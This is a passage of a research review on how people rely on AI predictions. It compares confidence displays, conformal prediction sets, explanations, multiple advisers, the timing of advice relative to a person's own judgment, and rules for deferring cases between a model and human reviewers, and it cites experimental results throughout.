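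The display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, so its effects may not come from confidence alone. Workers with the weakest classifier switched answers more often when they saw the shades, perhaps because the shades showed them more answers to switch to. Each group had only 20 to 24 people, and differences in their ability could explain part of these small effects.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, students answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with predictions from ChatGPT-5. Students who also saw the model's probability for each option were no more accurate (47.0%) than those who saw only the prediction (48.5%). Low sensitivity may explain this result. The model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so students had little warning of its errors.

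### Prediction sets

A prediction set lists every answer that is plausible according to the model's scores, so it is short when the model is confident and long when it is not. Conformal prediction builds these sets to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. In its basic form, a developer takes cases with known answers and records 1 minus the model's score for the right answer in each. The developer then sets a threshold that about 95% of these numbers fall at or below, with a small correction for the number of cases. For a new case, the set includes every answer for which 1 minus the score is at or below the threshold. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. It also holds only on average, so the longest sets may miss the right answer more than 5% of the time.

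*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people. Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew the rate.

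Conformal sets led to higher accuracy than lists of three on every task, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, people scored 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. The conformal sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and the largest gains came when they contained a single answer. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with a less efficient method that produced longer sets, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out needless alternatives when the model is confident.

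People given conformal sets were more accurate than the model's top answer only on the photographs, where people working alone were also more accurate than the model. On the emotion task, the model alone scored 67.2%. Conformal sets also tended to lower people's accuracy on kinds of object that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets.

The trial had no group that saw a single prediction with its probability, so it can't show that sets express doubt better than this obvious alternative. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the value of sets for human decisions is still unclear, because a guarantee about how often sets contain the right answer has no simple connection to a decision-maker's goals. Sets are also less useful when there are few possible answers. For a fact-checker choosing between "true" and "false",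 a set that contains both shows only that the model is unsure.

### Explanations and agreement

An explanation could help in a different way, by letting people judge the prediction for themselves. If the stated reason is bad, the fact-checker may notice that the answer is wrong, even when the model's confidence is high. But an explanation can also make any prediction look better supported, so people agree with the model more often whether it is right or wrong.

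The second effect was stronger in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, an experiment with 320 people. Participants read short profiles and predicted either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. They saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. People who saw neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions. Across the explanation conditions, agreement with the model rose at least as much when its prediction was wrong as when it was right.

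Such a rise in agreement improves accuracy only slightly. If a model is right 70% of the time on a two-way choice, and agreement rises by five percentage points on both its correct and wrong predictions, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. If agreement instead rises by three points on correct predictions and seven on wrong ones, accuracy doesn't change. With 80 people in each explanation condition, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a two-point gain.

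More persuasive explanations did not help. The extremely persuasive ones led to less agreement than the neutral ones, and people took much longer to answer after reading them. This is unsurprising, because the model was instructed to use the same style in every case, so a forceful explanation was no sign that the prediction was right.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance* measured the effects of the prediction and the explanation separately by revealing them in stages. Its 27 participants worked on puzzles that asked them to pick the missing panel of a visual pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the prediction. All of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction, since accuracy was 49.8% after it and 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence,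 on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the prediction (3.66 to 3.61) and then rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanation seems to have made people more confident without making them more accurate. Some of the added confidence could have come from looking at the puzzle a third time, since no group had a third look without an explanation.

In two further experiments, separate groups of 20 students received different kinds of support. In both experiments, the AI was right on six of the ten problems each student solved.

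| Task and support | Followed right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

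The differences between kinds of support on the puzzles were not statistically significant, and the explanations and probabilities came from different models. On the LSAT, students with AI-written explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group and scored higher than the model's 60%. They followed more of the right predictions and corrected more of the wrong ones, so a general rise in agreement can't explain the result. But the result is based on only four wrong predictions, and no group answered the LSAT questions unaided.

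### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against the risk of accepting it, which would explain why explanations help in some tasks and not in others. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch. If reading the explanation takes about as much effort as the task, people have no new reason to check.

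Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, including those for mazes they might have got wrong without the AI.

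In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path had no detectable effect on overreliance. In large mazes, where finding the exit unaided was slow, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") contained the same path but was tedious to follow, and people who had it accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. In an exploratory group of 15 people, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, which supports the idea that they choose how much effort to make.

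Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the path to help in medium mazes too, but it didn't. The study's larger limitation is that a maze path is unusually easy to check. People can tell for certain whether it is right by seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Most explanations can't be checked this way. The heatmap in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment showed which words had influenced the classifier, but a reader couldn't tell from those words whether the review was genuine. Similarly, someone who reads a well-argued account of why a student will probably pass can't tell from it that this student failed.

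The LSAT result fits the argument better because the questions are about reasoning in a short text, and a student can compare each step of the explanation with that text. A written explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to use because the reader has to translate it back into shapes and positions. This reading is plausible but unproven, since the LSAT and puzzle experiments also used different models and different problems. If it is right, a quotation from a source, with a link to the passage, would help a fact-checker more than a paragraph arguing that the claim is false.

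### Similarity scores in face matching

Some systems can show the score behind a prediction with almost no extra work. Face-matching software, for example, calculates how similar two photographs are and reports a match if the similarity is above a cut-off. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing the similarity score as well as the verdict would help people notice errors. 75 people judged 160 pairs of faces with advice that was right on 92.5% of them. For half of the pairs, they also saw the score as a percentage.

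Accuracy was 1.13 points higher with the scores, and all of the gain came from pairs where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was slightly lower with the scores, although that difference could be due to chance. The scores also made people more certain of their answers. Two earlier studies that Kokje and colleagues review found no gain in accuracy from similarity scores.

The similarity scores could have helped people spot wrong predictions, because the scores for those predictions mostly lay close to the software's cut-off. But people would have needed to know the cut-off and judge each score by its distance from it. The cut-off corresponded to a similarity of 60%, so a score of 62% meant a doubtful match, while 20% meant a confident mismatch. Converting the distance into a probability that the verdict is right would remove this step, though Kokje and colleagues did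 not test such a display.

### Several AI advisers at once

Displaying the answers of several models can also show doubt, because a split among them suggests a difficult case. In Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), 260 people received advice from one, three or five AIs on 50 cases. They predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each AI was a simple decision tree with 70% accuracy, and a language model wrote its reasons. Participants first answered without advice, and 64% of those answers were correct.

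Participants made better final decisions with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. The difference on reoffending was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. If the advisers' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But models that learn from the same data tend to share errors, and participants did not always follow the majority.

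Agreement among the advisers strongly affected what people did. With three advisers, the rates at which participants gave up their own answer for the majority's were as follows:

| Task | Panel | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | two to one | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | two to one | 31% | 25% |
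| Dating | unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | two to one | 37% | 35% |

A dissenting adviser made people less likely to give up a right answer, but also less likely to correct a wrong one. Within each row, people hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. The panel could still help them, because they followed its unanimous answers most, and those were more accurate than the answers of unaided people. Agreement thus served as a rough indicator of confidence in each case. With five advisers, accuracy improved when four agreed, but not when the panel split three to two, which also lowered people's confidence in their answers.

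Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the effect of unanimity partly to pressure to conform. Some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority, while others described treating the advice as a vote, which is a sensible way to use it. The statistical evidence for pressure is weak. People who reported more pressure switched to the majority's answer significantly more often in only one of nine combinations of task and panel size, and a single result like this could easily arise by chance. Average ratings of pressure were also low, at most 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Another 88 people saw panels of three with human faces, names and a conversational tone, but these features had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the advice.

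People who follow a unanimous panel are vulnerable when its members make the same mistakes, whatever their reason for following it. If an office asked one language model the same question three times and presented the replies as coming from three advisers, the replies would often agree even when they were wrong. The fact-checker would then have a strong reason to abandon a right answer, even though the three replies were really a single opinion.

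## Showing the prediction before or after the person's own judgment

A prediction can reach the fact-checker at different points in the work on a claim. The same verdict, with the same confidence and explanation beside it, may appear before the fact-checker has read any evidence or after an answer is already on record. Experiments have used at least six arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the fact-checker does, in order |
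|---|---|
| Prediction first | sees the prediction, reads the claim and the evidence, answers |
| Prediction with the evidence | sees everything at once, answers |
| After a first judgment | reads, records an answer, sees the prediction, keeps or changes the answer |
| On request | reads, may press a key to see the prediction, answers |
| After a delay | reads while the prediction loads, sees it, answers |
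| Only on contradiction | reads, records an answer, sees the prediction only if it differs, keeps or changes the answer |

Anchoring and confirmation bias both suggest that the order matters. Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to read unclear evidence as supporting it. Both give extra weight to whatever comes first. A fact-checker who sees the model's verdict of "false" first may notice mainly the weak points of a claim, while one who has already decided that the claim is true may look for reasons to dismiss the model's verdict. Showing the prediction first should therefore raise both h and f, the shares of right and wrong contrary advice that a person adopts, and asking for the person's judgment first should lower both.

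### Two experiments that seem to conflict

*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) found that predictions helped only when they came early. The study used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants secretly choose to split or steal a prize that averaged more than £13,000. If one steals and the other splits, the thief takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The contestants talk briefly before they choose. Nearly all say they will split, but 46% steal. People who watched these conversations guessed the choice correctly 53.5% of the time. An algorithm that used facial expressions, speech and details such as age and the size of the prize was right on 65.6% of clips it had not been trained on.

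In the main experiment, 597 people watched the same 20 clips and estimated the chance that a contestant would steal. A control group of 204 saw no flags. The others saw flags on four clips, marking two contestants as very likely to steal and two as very unlikely to. Three of the four flags were right, which participants did not know. For 202 people, the flag came before the clip. For the other 191, it came on the screen after the clip, where they entered their estimate. This later group was asked to think about their guess before moving on, but not to record it.

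| | No flags | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "unlikely" clips | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "likely" clips | 44% | 65% | 53% |
| Accuracy, "unlikely" clips | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Accuracy, "likely" clips | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Accuracy, clips that never had a flag | 55.0% | 58.1% | 55.6% |

Early flags raised accuracy significantly, but late flags did not. Most of the gain came from warnings about stealing, which people rarely suspected on their own. The early group was also about 3 points more accurate on clips without flags, even before the first flag appeared, a difference Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute to chance. After adjusting for this, they found that early flags raised accuracy by about 6 points on "unlikely" clips and 14 on "likely" ones.

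The researchers attribute the result to confirmation bias. When asked how they had judged the flagged clips, 71% of the early group described following the algorithm, alone or together with their own view, compared with 35% of the late group. The two groups thought the flags were about equally accurate, so a lower opinion of the algorithm can't explain why the late group relied on it less. Early flags also didn't seem to save effort, since both groups spent about the same time on each clip. Another possible reason is that the late group had to weigh the flag against their memory of the clip, whereas the early group could watch the contestant with the flag in mind.

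The early group judged about 64% of the flagged clips correctly. They could have reached that accuracy without being able to tell correct flags from incorrect ones, by agreeing with 78% of each.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also sorted 13 earlier studies by when they gave advice. Advice influenced people in all nine studies that gave it before they had formed a judgment, and in none of the four that gave it afterwards. But influencing people doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In one of the nine studies, 79% of participants agreed with a wrong opinion from a computer system.

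In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025), physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. They worked without AI advice, with advice shown beside the clinical information, or with advice shown after they had made an initial diagnosis. Physicians who saw the advice after their initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy best. Those without advice did worst on both measures.

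According to Yin and colleagues, physicians who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice studied the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more actively with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them. Thinking aloud may have strengthened this effect, because people who have to voice a response to the AI may consider its reasons more carefully than those who work in silence. Physicians in every condition thought aloud, so this doesn't by itself bias the comparison.

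"After" also meant different things in the two experiments. The physicians committed to a diagnosis and then saw advice whose reasons they could examine. The television viewers only had a guess in mind when they saw an unexplained flag about a clip that had already ended, so they had much less information for checking whether their guess or the flag was right.

### How a first judgment changes reliance

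Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two most common arrangements among professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists marked which of 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease, were present in X-rays of each of 40 dogs. An AI tool gave a probability for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the tool's output together with the X-ray. The other eight saw it after entering provisional diagnoses, which they could then change. The majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists was used as the correct answer.

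| | Output with the X-ray | Output after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Would ask a colleague about a finding that they marked and the AI did not | 11% | 6% |
| Called the AI useful for an image | 36% | 17% |

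The two rows that separate right from wrong AI output cover only the findings on which radiologists were least likely to disagree with each other. On these findings, people who made their own judgment first followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Showing the prediction first raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when the AI was wrong, so it would raise overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than two-thirds of the time. This tool was right on 94% of all findings.

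The overall difference in agreement was statistically significant, but most of the other differences are uncertain. The four-point gap when the output was wrong is smaller than its standard error. Overall accuracy is also a crude measure. Only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing as present would have scored 93%.

Radiologists who had entered provisional diagnoses changed only 70 of 10,560, and about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The average revision rates in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets were several times higher. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that returning to a finished diagnosis is like resuming a task after an interruption, and that people avoid the effort. Radiologists in this group also rated the tool much lower for speed, although they spent about as long on each image as the others.

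Second opinions followed a similar pattern. When radiologists marked a finding that required urgent care and the AI had not marked it, those who saw the output early would have consulted a colleague in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who had diagnosed first. These shares are imprecise because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. If the difference is real, an office that relies on staff to ask for help when they disagree with the model would get fewer requests after it started having them judge each case before seeing the prediction.

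Radiologists marked urgent findings that the AI flagged almost equally often whether they saw its output early (67%) or late (65%). For less urgent findings that it flagged, they marked 76% when they saw the output early and 65% when they saw it late. Perhaps people examine the image closely when a mistake would be dangerous and rely more on the flag otherwise.

People may resist late advice partly because they are confident in their first answers. In the visual-puzzle experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants rated their confidence in their first answers from 1 to 5. In the 206 cases where the AI then contradicted them, each extra point of confidence went with a 42% drop in the odds of adopting the AI's answer, after allowing for whether each answer was right. For someone who would otherwise switch half the time, one extra point would correspond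 to switching about 37% of the time. The researchers did not manipulate confidence, so this is only a correlation.

Advice shown after a person's own judgment can still have a substantial effect. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw advice from one source and then made a final forecast. On one estimate, they moved 65% of the way towards advice from a company's AI and 55% of the way towards advice from a personal AI or a human expert. That estimate gives more weight to large disagreements, and an average over participants gave lower figures, such as 41% for the personal AI. Numerical answers may also make it easier to accept some of the advice, because a forecaster can move part of the way towards it, while a fact-checker who has answered "true" can only keep the answer or reverse it.

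### Measures that make people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) makes the best-known argument for asking people to judge before they see the prediction. Its participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) recounts that people who judged before seeing wrong advice performed better and followed it less than people who saw the advice first, though neither group avoided the errors completely. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the first judgment works as a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance of the advice and makes a person reason about the case.

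Two other such measures are showing advice only on request and making people wait for a deliberately slow program. Of the three, a delay demands the least, because a person can wait without thinking about the case. Fogliato and colleagues report that, in earlier research, forcing measures improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI, but took more time and made people less willing to work with it.

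Agudo and colleagues tested whether the protection lasts until the final decision. They modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that rates the risk of reoffending in Catalan prisons and asks officials to confirm or modify its rating. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read testimony about three defendants. A fictitious AI then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its ratings fitted the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. One group confirmed or modified the AI's rating and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first. Both could choose a high, medium or low probability. In the case with the wrong rating, the shares who chose the answer that fitted the testimony were:

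| | Saw the AI's rating first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Decision with the AI's rating on the screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |

People who judged first were far more accurate until they saw the wrong rating, and then lost most of their advantage. The remaining nine-point difference on the second row was not statistically significant. Few people in either group adopted the AI's rating (25 of the 150 overall). The others who missed the right answer, more than 40% of each group, chose "medium", so the wrong rating left many people undecided.

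A second experiment tested 260 Spanish speakers on nine cases with clearer testimony. The AI was wrong in three of them. With its rating on the screen, 31.3% of the people who had judged first were right on all three, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the rating first. First judgments made without the rating were again more accurate than judgments made after seeing the wrong rating.

In both experiments, even the people who saw the AI's rating before giving their own judgment had already read the testimony. They had probably formed an opinion by then, like the television viewers who saw late flags. The experiments therefore test the effect of writing a judgment down, and may understate the difference between seeing a prediction before any of the evidence and seeing it after recording an answer.

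Other results are also mixed. Green and Chen (2019) had people predict whether defendants would miss a court date or be rearrested. Accuracy was highest when people made their own prediction first, though Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal. An earlier experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton with a similar design found neither anchoring nor a difference in accuracy. In Introzzi's doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people improved by similar amounts whether they saw the AI's advice with the task or after giving a first answer, and they relied on it about equally.

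### Predictions on request or only on contradiction

A procedure can show only some predictions instead of showing them all late. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of choosing which predictions to show. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from software that was right on 92.5% of pairs.

In one experiment, 80 people saw the prediction automatically for half of the pairs and could press a key to see it for the other half. They did so for 27% of those pairs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. When the prediction was right, people did slightly better if they saw it automatically. When it was wrong, they tended to do better if they had to ask for it, but that difference could be due to chance.

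People followed requested predictions more often than automatic ones, probably because they asked when they were undecided and then accepted the answer. Requesting a prediction therefore helped them when it was right but did not protect them when it was wrong. Showing predictions only on request improved accuracy on pairs where people never looked at a wrong prediction and reduced it on pairs where they never looked at a right one.

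In another experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict and could ask for the similarity score behind it. They asked for the score on only 13% of pairs. On those pairs they followed the verdict less than usual and were less accurate, mainly because they rejected correct verdicts. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people ask for a verdict when they are unsure of themselves and for a score when they doubt the verdict.

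In the last experiment, 86 people recorded a decision and saw the prediction only if it contradicted them. They also judged other pairs with the prediction always in view, and others without any prediction. Both kinds of advice raised accuracy significantly above working alone. The errors, as shares of all pairs, were:

| | Prediction always in view | Prediction only on contradiction |
|---|---|---|
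| Rejected a right prediction | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Gave a wrong answer after seeing the same wrong prediction | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the software's mistake without seeing its prediction | – | 1.9% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

When the software's answer was shown only if it contradicted the person's, people were right on 93.2% of pairs, slightly more often than the software alone. The improvement over always showing the answer was not statistically significant. Under this design, a person who makes the same mistake as the software sees no prediction and has no reason to look again. These shared mistakes accounted for most of the cases in which people ended up with the software's wrong answer.

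Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. For contradiction-only display, whether this holds depends on how reliance is measured. People who see only contrary advice will accept a smaller share of it than people who also see the many predictions they already agree with. In their final answers, however, people with contradiction-only display agreed with more of the right predictions (96% against 94%) and more of the wrong ones (38% against 28%).

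We can calculate h and f directly from the first answers. Before seeing any prediction, people were right on about 88% of pairs. When a prediction contradicted their answer, they adopted it 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong. They distinguished right from wrong predictions much better than people did in the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, where the averages were 34% and 20%. Interrupting people only when the prediction disagrees with them may prompt them to look again carefully, especially when they can still compare both photographs. The 16% is a rough figure because it is based on only a few hundred judgments of wrong predictions.

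### Whether relative accuracy explains the conflict

Much of the disagreement between these studies would disappear if timing mainly changed people's readiness to take advice. As with accuracy statements, whether more readiness helps depends on which party is more accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that early display gives h = 0.7 and f = 0.5, while late display gives h = 0.34 and f = 0.2. Discrimination is then nearly the same under both, with a d′ of about 0.52 and 0.43. The formula for accuracy with advice gives these results for the fact-checker, and for a specialist who uses a weaker model:

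| | Person alone | Model alone | Early display | Late display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker | 65% | 80% | 78% | 72% |
| Specialist | 85% | 70% | 80% | 83% |

Per 1,000 claims, early display adds 196 right answers for the fact-checker and takes away 65, while late display adds 95 and takes away 26. For the specialist, early display adds 74 and takes away 128, while late display adds 36 and takes away 51. Late display is better than early display for the specialist, but the specialist would be more accurate without the model.

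With these rates, early display is better whenever the model's odds of being right, q/(1 − q), are more than 0.83 times the person's, p/(1 − p). If the model is right 80% of the time, early display is better for anyone who is less than about 83% accurate alone.

This account fits the television experiment. On the clips that could carry a flag, viewers without flags were right 52% of the time and the flags were right 75% of the time, so relying more on the flags was bound to help. The illustrative rates predict a nine-point lead for early display, which matches the actual lead, though that falls to about seven points after allowing for the early group's higher accuracy on other clips. But the rates overstate both groups' accuracy by about seven points, because viewers resisted the flags more than the example assumes.

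*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. They scored 85% with the AI as a first opinion, 82% with the AI as a second opinion, and 75% with conventional resources only. The AI alone scored 87%. For a person at 75% and a model at 87%, the illustrative rates give similar results: 85% with early display and 80% with late display. The match is partly luck, because the trial's scores were marks on a test with several parts, not shares of right answers. The overall difference between first and second opinion could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient.

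In the face-matching experiment, the software was more accurate than people, so early display should have led to accuracy about two points higher than contradiction-only display. But contradiction-only display did at least as well, because people accepted more than half of the correct contrary predictions even after recording an answer. The assumption that a first judgment sharply lowers h was wrong for this task.

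When people see the prediction before judging a case, they give no first answer to compare with their final one. Berger and colleagues therefore estimate a reliance rate for each case by taking the share of people without advice who disagreed with the AI, and calculating the proportion by which this share was lower among people with advice. If the share was higher among people with advice, they set the rate to zero. With few people per case, this can make random differences between the groups look like reliance, because only chance differences towards the advice count. Rates observed after a first judgment and rates estimated for early display may therefore differ partly because they were measured differently.

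### When a first judgment improves discrimination

Relative accuracy is also a poor explanation for the results in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, where physicians were most accurate with late advice and least accurate with none. The illustrative rates can produce that order only if the model's odds of being right are between 0.71 and 0.83 times the physician's. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the physicians would have to be between 83% and 85% accurate alone. Even then, late display would beat early display by less than a percentage point. A change in readiness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, and the better discrimination that Yin and colleagues report probably explains the rest.

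Better discrimination can outweigh the loss of readiness. If the fact-checker had the rates from contradiction-only face matching (h = 0.59 and f = 0.16), accuracy would be 79% with late display, slightly above the 78% with early display. With the same rates, the specialist would reach 87%, two points higher than when working alone, even though the model is right only 70% of the time. Neither of the two sets of illustrative rates gives the specialist this gain.

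The experiments suggest that such a gain depends partly on whether the person has enough skill to form a first judgment worth defending, and whether the disagreement points to something the person can check. The physicians had clinical information and the AI's reasons, and the face matchers had two photographs. The television viewers had little skill at the task and no clip to check. These experiments differ in many other ways, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require an experiment that varies the timing of the advice and access to the evidence separately.

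The effect of deciding before seeing the AI's input may also depend on how difficult the case is. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced physiatrists, doctors who specialise in rehabilitation, diagnosed swallowing disorders from video, both with the AI's input shown alongside the video and with the input shown after they had made their own decision. Deciding first improved performance on cases of medium difficulty, where disagreement with the AI led doctors to reflect, but could lower it on difficult cases. The researchers attribute this to professional identity, since a late contradiction challenges a judgment that the doctor has already made, and senior experts have the most standing to lose. A simpler possibility is that doctors' own accuracy falls more than the AI's on difficult cases, in which case the same amount of resistance to the AI would make them lose more right answers.

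For the easier cases, Fogliato and colleagues see the opposite danger, that doctors accept input shown alongside the video without examining it. A single rule for all cases may therefore be a poor choice. The researchers suggest choosing the arrangement for each finding based on the AI's confidence, but they did not test this.

A recorded first judgment can be useful even if the person later changes it. In the first mock-defendant experiment, many people recorded the right answer before the wrong rating led them to change it. A procedure that keeps only the final decision loses that information. Agudo and colleagues propose that the person judge first, the AI then give a second opinion to catch possible mistakes, and someone else settle the disagreements.

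## Dividing cases between the model and people

In the procedures considered so far, a person makes every final decision. Under selective automation, an office also has to choose which cases a person still needs to see.

Engineers designing control systems faced a similar choice long before language models existed. An influential scale by Sheridan and Verplank had ten levels, from full human control to full automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined this scale by separating four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A fact-checking system might search for sources and estimate the chance that a claim is false, but leave the verdict to a person.

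Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them. They therefore judge a design mainly by its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which a person and a computer performed worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Automating the choice between options lowered people's workload but improved performance only slightly.

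Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, accept that models of this kind may not describe how those operators behave. The levels also apply to a whole type of work at once, so they can help an office decide whether to automate verdicts, but not which of tomorrow's 1,000 claims to leave to the model.

### Learning to defer

Research on learning to defer addresses this narrower question. Its basic rule is to hand a case to a person when the person's expected accuracy on it exceeds the model's. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives the rule for tasks in which every error costs the same. If the model has information I about a case, it should defer when

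P(the person is right, given I) > P(the likeliest answer is true, given I)

A person who is less accurate than the model overall can still be the better judge of some cases, because the comparison is separate for each case. The fact-checker described earlier followed a model's 600 confident answers, judged the other 400 claims alone and got 830 of the 1,000 right. If the model decides the 600 claims by itself, the total is still 830, but the office no longer depends on the fact-checker's willingness to follow the model, and the fact-checker reads 400 claims instead of 1,000.

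If a model makes the best possible use of its information, a person can beat it only by using information the model doesn't have. A fact-checker might phone the person quoted in a claim, for example, or a doctor might notice that a patient looks tired. Real models make mistakes with the information they have, so a person can also beat them by using the same information better.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces research on deferral to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, who presented it as a way to improve accuracy and fairness. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag treated prediction and deferral as a single learning problem. A model trained this way can specialize in the cases it will keep and do worse on those it will hand over to people.

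To apply the rule, an office has to know how accurate people will be on the cases they receive. Records of their past work may be a poor guide, because people respond to the procedure itself. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* that many theoretical models assume human answers don't depend on how the AI's advice is presented. They cite work by Bondi and colleagues in which people could do better if they were told that the AI had deferred a case to them but were not shown its prediction.

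### Comparing the model with people who see its prediction

In their study of online fact-checkers, Agarwal and colleagues developed a method that takes people's responses into account. Let x be the model's calibrated probability that a statement is true. V(x) is the probability that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing x. If the model decides alone, it chooses the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The office should automate the case when

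max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and otherwise give it to a person. The two cases below are illustrative, with invented figures for the human decisions:

| Out of 100 statements | x = 0.95 | x = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Model right if it decides alone | 95 | 55 |
| Person rightly overrules the model | 2 | 27 |
| Person wrongly overrules the model | 12 | 19 |
| Person right after seeing x | 85 | 63 |
| More accurate choice | automate | give to a person |

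At x = 0.95, the person overrules the model 14 times and is right twice. At x = 0.55, the person overrules it 46 times and is right 27 times, because the model's answer is only slightly more accurate than chance.

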